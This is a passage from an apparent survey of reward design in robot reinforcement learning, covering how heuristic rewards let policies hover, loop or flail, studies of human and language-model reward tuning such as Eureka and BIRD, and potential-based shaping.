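The hand that hovers at the drawer handle can serve as a calculation. Suppose an arm earns 0.95 at every step while it hovers beside its goal. The cabinet's distance term has that value, before weighting, at a distance of 0.16. Suppose also that success ends the attempt and gives a single bonus $B$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering forever is worth

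$$0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.99^2 \times 0.95 + \cdots = \frac{0.95}{1-0.99} = 95$$

Finishing at once earns the bonus $B$, so the arm learns not to finish if $B$ is below 95, even though a bonus of 50 looks large next to a reward of 0.95.

The same result follows from considering a single step. Waiting one more step adds a reward of 0.95 but delays the bonus, which reduces its value by 1 per cent. Waiting therefore gives a higher return whenever 1 per cent of $B$ is less than 0.95. A time limit lowers the total value of hovering, to about 60 for a limit of 100 steps, but does not change this comparison. An arm that can observe the time would hover until the last step and then finish.

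The threshold rises with the discount factor, from 9.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 950 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An engineer who raises $\gamma$ to make the robot plan further ahead can therefore cause the arm to learn to hover under a reward that worked before. The problem goes away if the attempt continues after success and the arm keeps receiving its distance reward.

A bonus that the robot can collect repeatedly has a similar effect. If the arm earns 1 each time it touches the handle, and it can let go and touch it again every 20 steps, the cycle is worth $1/(1-0.99^{20})$, or about 5.5. The robot therefore gets more from repeating the cycle than from a single final reward worth less than that. Dharna and colleagues retell a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle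 and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents that earned reward for damaging enemy units let some units' shields regrow so that they could damage them again.

Engineers can stop a robot from repeating a cycle to collect the same bonus by giving each bonus only once, or by subtracting reward for every step away from the goal. The second method is the idea behind potential functions.

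A reward term for partial success can distort the learned behaviour even if the robot doesn't collect it repeatedly. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and one reward term depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, because this raised its bottom face to about the height it would have in a stack and was easier than grasping, lifting and placing the block.

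### A tracking reward that favours uneven errors

Locomotion rewards can distort the task in a less visible way. The Isaac Gym reward for Anymal, a quadruped that has to follow velocity commands, includes the term $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the velocity error in metres per second. The task reward is $-e^2$. At any single step, a smaller error always earns more under both rewards.

They can disagree when averaged over many steps. One policy might follow forward commands perfectly but ignore sideways ones, so that its error is 0 half of the time and 1 m/s the other half. Another might always have an error of 0.6 m/s.

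| Policy | Average of $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ | Average of $-e^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0 half the time, 1 m/s otherwise | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Steady error of 0.6 m/s | 0.24 | −0.36 |

The heuristic gives the uneven policy more than twice the reward of the steady one, even though the steady policy does better at the task. These figures come from arithmetic on the reward code with its other terms left out, not from a training run, so they don't show that PPO would learn an uneven policy.

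This happens because the exponential flattens out at large errors. Reducing an error from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s raises the term by only 0.02, while reducing one from 0.4 to 0.3 m/s raises it by 0.17. The same reductions raise the task reward by 0.19 and 0.07, so the task reward favours fixing the larger error. A learner with limited capacity therefore gains more heuristic reward by improving on commands it already follows fairly well than on those it follows worst. The example also shows how strict the condition in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is, since even a heuristic that increases with the task reward at every step can misrank policies if the relationship is not linear.

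The same exponential causes a different problem near zero error, where it is almost flat. Bora's humanoid had this tracking term and still received 0.85 of the maximum at a drift of 0.2 m/s. When commanded to stand still, it crept forward every time. Bora explains that the reward lost to a small drift $v$ is about $v^2/0.25$, which shrinks much faster than $v$. Any other benefit proportional to $v$, such as easier balance while stepping slightly forward, therefore outweighs the loss when $v$ is small enough. If the benefit were 0.4 per m/s, for instance, the total reward would be highest at a drift of about 0.05 m/s.

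Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, with a weight of 1.5, that applied only when the command was zero. Measured drift was then 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The penalty works because its slope stays the same near zero speed, so it can cancel a benefit that is also proportional to speed.

### Penalties, style terms and weights

The Ant's constant of 0.5 stops penalties from making an early fall attractive, but they can still make it attractive not to move. With the Anymal tracking term, a robot that never moves has an error equal to the commanded speed. If the commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s along one axis, that robot receives 44 per cent of the maximum tracking reward on average. Perfect tracking would add 0.56 per step. If walking adds more than 0.56 in penalties for energy, jerky commands and joint speed, standing still has the higher $H$.

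Smaller penalties can also lead the robot to stand still, even though walking well would score higher, because a clumsy early policy incurs the penalties and gains almost nothing in tracking. By the check described earlier, this is a failure to learn, to which the penalties contributed. Raising the penalties gradually, as Bohlinger and Peters do, can help, but not if standing still is the best policy once the penalties reach full strength.

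Reward terms for style can rule out good solutions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that should walk fast but is also rewarded for walking like a person, which may prevent it from finding a faster gait that looks nothing like a human's. Suppose the human-like gait makes progress of 1.0 per step and the other gait 1.5, and the style term is worth 1 per step for the human-like gait and 0 for the other. If training maximises $J + \lambda H$, where $J$ is progress and $H$ is the style term, the human-like gait has the higher total when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. More training does not help if the weight is too high, because the learner has already found the policy with the higher total.

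The example also shows why badly scaled weights do so much damage. The engineer can't work out the critical value of $\lambda$ from the formula alone, because it depends on how much faster the strange gait is, which nobody knows before finding that gait. If the strange gait made progress of 1.2 instead, the critical value would be 0.2.

The rules for ending an attempt can also restrict gaits. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed the usual rule that ends a simulated humanoid's attempt once its torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues' algorithm searches for many different gaits, which they classified by how long each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that a value of zero was impossible, but the robot dropped down and slid forward on its hips with its torso and hands in the air and both feet hardly touching the ground. The account does not say whether sliding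 was faster than walking, so it shows only that the rule keeps the learner from finding workable gaits.

### A humanoid trained in four stages

Unusually, Bora's study follows one policy through a whole training pipeline. The policy controls the 11 joints of the legs and waist of a simulated robot that is 1.91 m tall and weighs 69 kg. Training with PPO took about 14 hours on a laptop's graphics processor, over four stages that added new skills. All the results come from simulation and from a single random starting point, so they show that particular faults occurred but not how common they are.

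Leaving a term out of the reward can also distort the learned behaviour. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist because the settings came from another robot, which turns by rotating its hips. The waist then stayed at its limit of 45 degrees at every step. If a reward has no term for a joint, training pushes the joint in whichever direction gives even a slight advantage, until something stops it.

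The training statistics did not reveal the twisted waist as a problem. The policy with the twisted waist earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 per cent of attempts, while the corrected policy earned 25.7 and fell in 5.3 per cent. The rewards are not strictly comparable because their formulas differ, but the lower fall rate is a real advantage. The twisted posture is a fault only because the engineer wanted an upright robot whose waist is free to turn, and neither the reward nor the fall rate measured that. Bora later gave the robot commands for the waist angle and rewarded it for following them.

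Bora argues that other numbers in the pipeline can be as misleading as rewards. The leg-lift training raised the target height whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The hip of the lifting leg, the most important joint, missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees), but averaging over the other nine joints and the rest of the motion reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.07 radians. The training therefore raised the target height seven times, as fast as the settings allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. Adding a rule against falling did not help, because a robot with both feet down doesn't fall. Bora recommends using the largest error instead of the average and checking directly that the lifted foot carries no weight.

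The final evaluation can also be wrong, in which case comparing $J$ for two policies does not reliably show which is better. In one test, 88 per cent of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 m/s, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side. All the robots had started together, so each push hit every robot at the same point in its stride. When Bora varied the timing, 3 per cent of walking robots fell after the weak push and 47 per cent after the strong one, pooled over four directions.

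### More capable learners and worse results

Dharna and colleagues include two more robot cases, but neither involves an ordinary heuristic formula. In one, a simulated claw was rewarded by people who compared video clips, and it learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues for depth solved the problem. In the other, a program chose the physical forces acting on two learners and was rewarded for widening the gap between their scores. It was supposed to find forces that one learner could handle and the other could not yet. Instead, it apparently learned to tell the two apart and applied stronger forces to one of them. The collection consists of surprising cases, so it cannot show how often heuristic rewards go wrong.

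Pan and colleagues tested this more systematically, though their tasks were traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies and trained policy networks of different sizes on them, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly as larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, small networks controlling a merging car learned to slip into the traffic, while large ones learned to stop on the ramp. The researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real heuristics fail.

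The kind of flaw in a proxy seems to matter. As networks grew, three of the four proxies that replaced one quantity with another did harm, compared with one of the four that had the right quantities but the wrong weights. These are small numbers, and the length of training can also matter. A wrong weight in the Atari game did no harm in larger networks, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

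Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would have given little protection, because Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the two had a clear positive correlation. The correlation also depends on the behaviour used to measure it. For average speed and commuting time on the merging road, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation across policies from their own training runs, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues report a positive one under human-like driving.

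In robotics, a heuristic reward that works with one algorithm may therefore fail with a better one. A reward can look safe because the network is too small to find the hovering strategy, or because the run ends before the strategy appears. But greater capability doesn't always lead to worse results. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game's score, which counts destroyed enemies. Larger networks shot less, flew better and survived much longer, and they scored more because the plane also earns points for passing checkpoints.

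## Tuning rewards by trial and error, by people and by language models

Most heuristic rewards are developed by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula, trains a policy on it, watches what the robot does, adjusts a weight or adds a term, and trains again. Bora found the twisted waist and the creeping humanoid this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a joke name for the procedure, "graduate student descent", after the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

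*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars. For eight of these, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

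### What watching the policy catches and misses

Trial and error removes the crudest faults. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that the designers had noticed any such behaviour and tuned the rewards to remove it. But milder faults remained. In one racing game, the cars did not take the fastest line, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

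Other faults don't show up in the trained behaviour. Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crashing car the higher total. For example, suppose a car earns 1 per metre of progress and loses 100 for a collision. On a trip of one kilometre, the car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, and the parked car scores 0.

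The same arithmetic gives the crash rate that a reward tolerates. If driving earns 1 per metre, a policy that crashes once every $X$ metres breaks even with parking when the penalty is $X$. A penalty of 100 therefore favours driving over parking as long as the car gets more than 100 metres between crashes. For a rate of one crash per 100 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 100,000. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious of them would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

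Designers have a practical reason to set such low penalties. As with walking robots, a realistic penalty may teach an early policy not to move, and a designer who sees a motionless car will lower the penalty. The lower value helps early in training, but it stays in the formula that is supposed to define good driving.

Knox and colleagues object to this mixing of roles. They consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward, which only helps the learner, and for correcting the task reward when a trained policy reveals something the designer failed to specify. In the driving papers, 13 of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping terms, such as penalties for changing lanes. None of the eight such papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely identified which part of the reward was shaping and which part measured the task.

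### Rewards that suit one algorithm

An engineer who tunes a reward tests it with a particular algorithm, discount factor and length of training. The reward may work only with those. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly.

Their definition uses a "learning context", which is a combination of algorithm, settings and environment. Let $M(h, D)$ be the average task score of policies trained on the reward $h$ in a set $D$ of learning contexts. A reward $h_1$ is overfitted to a smaller set $D_1$ if there is another reward $h_2$ for which

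$$M(h_1, D_1) > M(h_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(h_1, D) < M(h_2, D)$$

Booth and colleagues returned to the grid world of Singh and colleagues, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat and a reward is a table of four numbers. They restricted each number to nine values and dropped the combinations that obviously reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward, in episodes of 200 steps, and counted the steps on which each agent was fed throughout training. The score therefore depends on both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

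These agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Booth and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$ and the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimates. They then compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards: Q-learning, PPO, A2C (a policy-gradient method), and DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks).

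For each pair of contexts, they ranked the rewards by score and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
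| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Even the highest value, 0.25, means that only about five in eight pairs of rewards ranked the same way under both algorithms. Results with PPO are therefore almost no use for predicting which of two rewards would do better with DDQN.

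Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score is an average over ten agents, and random variation in the scores pushes tau towards zero even if the true rankings agree. But the largest differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated those experiments many more times. One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Across 1,000 further runs at $\gamma = 0.8$, agents trained on it were fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 of 400,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the range was 5,000 to 20,000.

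PPO and A2C did agree on the best of the 107 rewards, which was the task reward itself (1 for being fed and 0 otherwise). The grid is small enough for an agent to find food and water by wandering, so a heuristic can help less here than it does with a cabinet drawer.

Overfitting also undermines comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tunes its reward while developing a new algorithm with an extra component, then removes the component to measure its contribution. The score may fall only because the reward was tuned with the component in place. A rival algorithm tested on the same reward has the same disadvantage. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers define two rewards, one to state the problem and one as a setting of the learning algorithm.

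### Experts who judged single steps

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for the grid. They recruited 30 participants from four American universities, mostly doctoral students. They used the label "expert" fairly loosely, since anyone who had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning qualified, and seven participants were undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Those who produced one of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus.

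All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it, and they tried about four different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues judged the final rewards using value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the grid. This ruled out failed learning as the cause of a bad result. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to a policy that did as well at the task as the best policy for the task reward, but only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners. Although participants had only four numbers to set, more than half wrote a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout.

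The recordings suggest why. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers in that order. One reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and relieving thirst matters more than relieving hunger. The resulting reward was 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

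By a rough calculation, the agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going to eat. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in this participant's grid. The agent earns 0.3 per step walking to the food, or 2.7. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent eats for about ten steps and earns 10. It then walks back hungry and thirsty and earns -9. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, ignoring trips on which thirst returns before the agent reaches the food. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps and averages 0.17 even if it is thirsty on one step in ten. Each reward is reasonable for its own state, but the learner maximises the total, which also depends on how long the agent spends in each state.

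Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating, and those who noticed the problem did not always fix it. One participant remarked that the agent would stay at the water to collect a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layouts. They trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an earlier reward beat the final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The test is lenient because an earlier reward had to lead with only one algorithm, and by only 20,000 over 5,000 episodes,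 which is four extra steps of being fed per 200-step episode.

None of these people was designing a robot's reward, which can have dozens of terms. (Lee and colleagues later tried their training method on rewards written by twelve students.) But the mistake of judging states one at a time can also lead an engineer to write a reward that makes a hand hover at the drawer handle.

### Scoring a reward against a person's preferences

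One remedy is to make designers compare whole attempts before they train anything. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a score that does this. Somebody first watches pairs of recorded attempts and says which of each pair is better. The coefficient is then Kendall's tau between these judgements and the order in which the reward function places the same attempts:

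$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, $Q$ the number they rank in opposite orders, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the person. If 12 of 15 pairs are in the same order and three are in opposite orders, the reward scores 9/15, or 0.6. Computing the score requires only recordings, so it can update as soon as a designer changes a weight.

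Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, one researcher's preferences between them, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, against 20 per cent for the other five. The six also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower, although they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

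The difference in landings is large but comes from very few people. In the group without the coefficient, the mean and its standard error were both 0.20. With five participants, this happens when one person's reward works almost every time and the other four rewards almost never work. One more participant with a successful reward would have doubled the group's average.

A perfect score on 15 pairs also doesn't test behaviour that is missing from the clips. The clips came from agents trained on various rewards, to make the behaviour diverse, but a policy trained on the final reward may do something none of them show. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost any heuristic misranks some pair of policies, and a small sample can easily leave that pair out.

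### Language models that write the reward code

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of this trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka, by Ma and colleagues. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, the language model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any built-in reward removed. The model writes a batch of reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It then gives the model a summary of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

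In one round on a task where a robot arm must press a button, the model wrote eight rewards. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded. All eight rewards had passed the checks for coding errors, so reading and running the code was no substitute for training policies on them.

Later systems change how the search proceeds and what chooses the winner:

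| System | Main change to the search | What chooses the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the single best reward | Task score |
| REvolve | Keeps several populations of rewards and combines them | People's preferences between videos, or a task score in its automated version |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of past rewards, so it can return to an earlier branch | Task score |
| R* | Moves terms from one reward to another and refits the weights | Task score |
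| CARD | Writes one reward per round and rejects it before training if it ranks stored failures above stored successes | Nothing: it keeps revising the same reward |
| RDA | Splits the task into subtasks | A vision-language model, which rates images of the policy at work |

Other variants restore some human input. Text2Reward lets a person watch a video and comment on it in ordinary language. DrEureka, which is meant for real robots, adds an instruction to produce stable and smooth motion.

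The search optimises whatever measure is used to pick the winning reward. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, the language model proposes the reward $\tilde r$ and the selection signal is the fitness $F$. If $F$ is the true success rate, a reward that leads the policy to hover loses, because that policy never opens the drawer. But many simulated tasks have no success rate, only a reference reward, which may itself be a heuristic formula. A search that picks winners by the reference reward will favour any candidate that leads policies to exploit the reference reward's flaws, even if the candidate looks quite different from it.

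### Six systems on equal terms

Developers usually test these systems with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, which makes published results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces a common test bed, BIRD, and runs the six systems in the table on it. All six used Claude Opus 5 to write rewards. Each system except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. The 21 tasks covered robot-arm manipulation, control of simple simulated bodies, robotic care for a patient, and humanoid walking or crawling.

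REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid. The other systems did not rank in a consistent order. CARD trained only about a tenth as much and did worse, though by less than the difference in computation would lead one to expect.

Later rounds added less and less, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts the weights after the first round. Revision still helps on hard tasks. With a budget of 16 rewards, writing all of them at once gave the worst results on opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. How the 16 were divided into rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten arm tasks.

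The search did not rediscover the rewards that the benchmark designers had written. The BIRD team measured the distance between generated and reference rewards with a method that ignores some differences that can't affect the best policy. Across four systems and ten arm tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one of 40 cases and rose in ten. Smaller distances were not associated with higher scores. Quite different formulas can evidently lead to equally good policies, as one would expect of rewards that serve as learning aids.

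The team then switched 30 design choices on and off in three of the systems, on nine tasks. Four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most on its own reward during training, rather than the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- choosing winners by task success;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

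The environment's source code, feedback on each reward term and tips on reward engineering showed no clear benefit. With 30 tests at this level of confidence, about one useless choice would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be spurious. The team added five simple choices to RDA to build a new system, which had no access to the benchmark score but outranked every published system except REvolve. A version that selected winners by the reference reward, or by task success where the benchmark recorded it, outranked every published system, including REvolve.

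BIRD used one learning algorithm for all the rewards on a given benchmark, so the comparison does not show whether the winning rewards would work with another algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that people can overfit rewards to a single algorithm, and an automated search could do the same. It also tries many more rewards than a person can in an hour, which gives it more chances to find one that suits only that algorithm.

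### High scores and strange movements

Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced them. They rated how fully each policy completed its task. Except for the simple simulated bodies, they also rated how natural the movement was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on the arm tasks, but only 0.36 for patient care and 0.26 for the humanoid.

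Of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking or crawling, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing wildly. To find out whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the team wrote two movements by hand. In one, the robot hopped while facing backwards, and in the other it rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies, so the reference rewards give such behaviour a high score whichever algorithm trains on them.

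In the patient-care tasks, one policy for scratching an itch also scored well on the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The two raters were both authors on the study and knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The team also picked clips to cover a wide range of scores, so nine out of 67 doesn't estimate how often training produces odd behavior that scores highly. However, the hopping and the 3 kilonewtons of force don't depend on the raters' judgment.

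Whether unnatural movement is a failure depends on the task. If "walk" means "move forward at 1 metre per second while upright", a flailing robot that does this has a high $J$, and a low naturalness rating means only that the robot surprised the raters. Requiring the robot to look human could then exclude better gaits, as with the fast walker from Lee and colleagues.

But "walking" also describes a manner of moving. Someone who asks a robot to walk doesn't expect it to hop backwards, and most buyers wouldn't accept a robot that did. By the test for separating learning aids from requirements, a recognisable gait is therefore a requirement that the benchmark's designers left out of the reward formula. Flailing can also be a fault regardless of how it looks, because it wastes energy, wears out joints and endangers bystanders.

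The other two cases are easier to judge. A robot that rocks in place doesn't get anywhere, so it fails on either reading, and its high reward is clearly a distortion. The scratching policy did what the instruction literally asked, but it could have injured the patient. Someone asking for help with an itch wouldn't think to add that the robot mustn't crush their arm, and neither would most people who write task descriptions for a language model.

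Replacing the reference reward with a judge that watches videos doesn't solve this yet. Contact force is nearly invisible on video, and the speed of a clumsy gait is hard to estimate. The vision-language model in BIRD was also least accurate on the best policies. Its ratings of those policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The model's ratings thus become less reliable for choosing between good policies as the policies improve, although these figures come from small samples.

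### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) classified the rewards that two automated systems wrote for 20 simulated tasks with robotic hands. One was Eureka. The other, URDP, uses a language model to choose the reward's terms and a statistical search to set their weights.

| Outcome of training on the generated reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
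| High reward but failure at the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Reward and success rate both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

The first outcome is reward hacking, which Yang and colleagues call specification gaming. In a task where two hands open a pair of scissors, the language model wrote a reward for the scissors being open. The policy held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward. The second outcome is a failure to learn rather than a distortion of the task. In a pot-lifting task, the language model added a term for the pot's upward speed. This seems sensible, but the speed fluctuates so much from step to step that training made no progress. For both systems, useless rewards were at least twice as common as hacked ones.

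If the system compares rewards by success rate, a hacked reward like the one for scissors wastes a training run but does little further harm, because the policy fails at the task and the system doesn't select the reward. The percentages describe rewards the systems wrote along the way, not the ones they finally returned.

Yang and colleagues propose a rival method, so high failure rates help their case, and their table of failures covers only the two competitors. URDP may come partly from the same group, since the names Y. Yang and M. Xin appear on both papers. Yang and colleagues ran both systems themselves with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, so the failure rates depend on that model as well as the search methods, and a better model might write fewer bad rewards.

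Their own method does the trial and error in advance. They took about 140 generated rewards for 14 of the tasks, trained policies on 30 weightings of each, and used the results to estimate which terms affect success. For a new task, the language model receives these estimates and gives zero weight to terms with no estimated effect on success. On the six remaining tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 0.85 without any rounds of revision. When the language model had to guess the effects from the task description instead, the average fell to 0.09.

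The 4,200 preparatory training runs took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors. Eureka needed four rounds of revision per task, each taking about an hour on the same hardware, so the preparation saves more time than it took after roughly a dozen new tasks, provided that they involve the same kinds of physical quantities.

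## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the engineer adds a heuristic to the task reward in a form that provably cannot change which policy is best. This rules out distortion before training, whereas trial and error reveals it only after somebody has trained a policy on the distorted reward.

A year earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm had tried to train a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

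To prevent this, the engineer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number. States that seem closer to success get higher numbers. At each step the robot receives, on top of the task reward $r$, the shaping reward

$$f_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The robot therefore gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. For example, a bicycle that turns away from the goal loses the reward it gained by approaching.

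### Why every policy keeps its rank

Over the first $N$ steps of an attempt, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as the attempt continues. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy has no influence on where the robot starts. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's score by the same amount:

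$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_0)\big]$$

This proves policy invariance, meaning that the same policies are optimal with and without the shaping reward. It also proves that shaping preserves the order of all policies and the gaps in value between them, so, as Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. Potential-based shaping is thus one of the cases, rare according to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, in which two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

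A chain of three positions shows how potential-based shaping differs from an ordinary bonus. The robot begins at the start and can step forward to the middle. From there it can step forward to the goal, step back, or stay. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 in the middle and 0 at the goal.

Stepping from the start to the middle earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Stepping back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so the loop earns nothing however often the robot repeats it. If the engineer instead gives a reward of 1 for each forward step, the same loop earns $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots$, or about 5.26.

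| Behaviour from the start | Task reward only | With 1 per forward step | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Go to the middle and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding each forward step only once would stop the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which behaviour scores best. For example, a single bonus for gripping a drawer handle could make a slow, careful pull score higher than a quick one-finger tug, even if the task reward favours speed.

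Potentials also fix the problem of the hovering arm, which earned 0.95 per step for being close and so finished its task only for a bonus above 95. If the engineer instead uses 0.95 as the potential for being close, each step of hovering earns $0.99 \times 0.95 - 0.95 = -0.0095$, a discounted total of −0.95 over an endless attempt. Finishing at once earns the bonus $B$ minus 0.95. That is exactly $B$ more than hovering, so any positive bonus makes finishing the better choice.

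### What happens when an attempt ends

In the chain, the goal is deliberately given a potential of 0, although it is the best place to be. When an attempt ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ no longer has time to shrink, and it depends on where the robot ended up.

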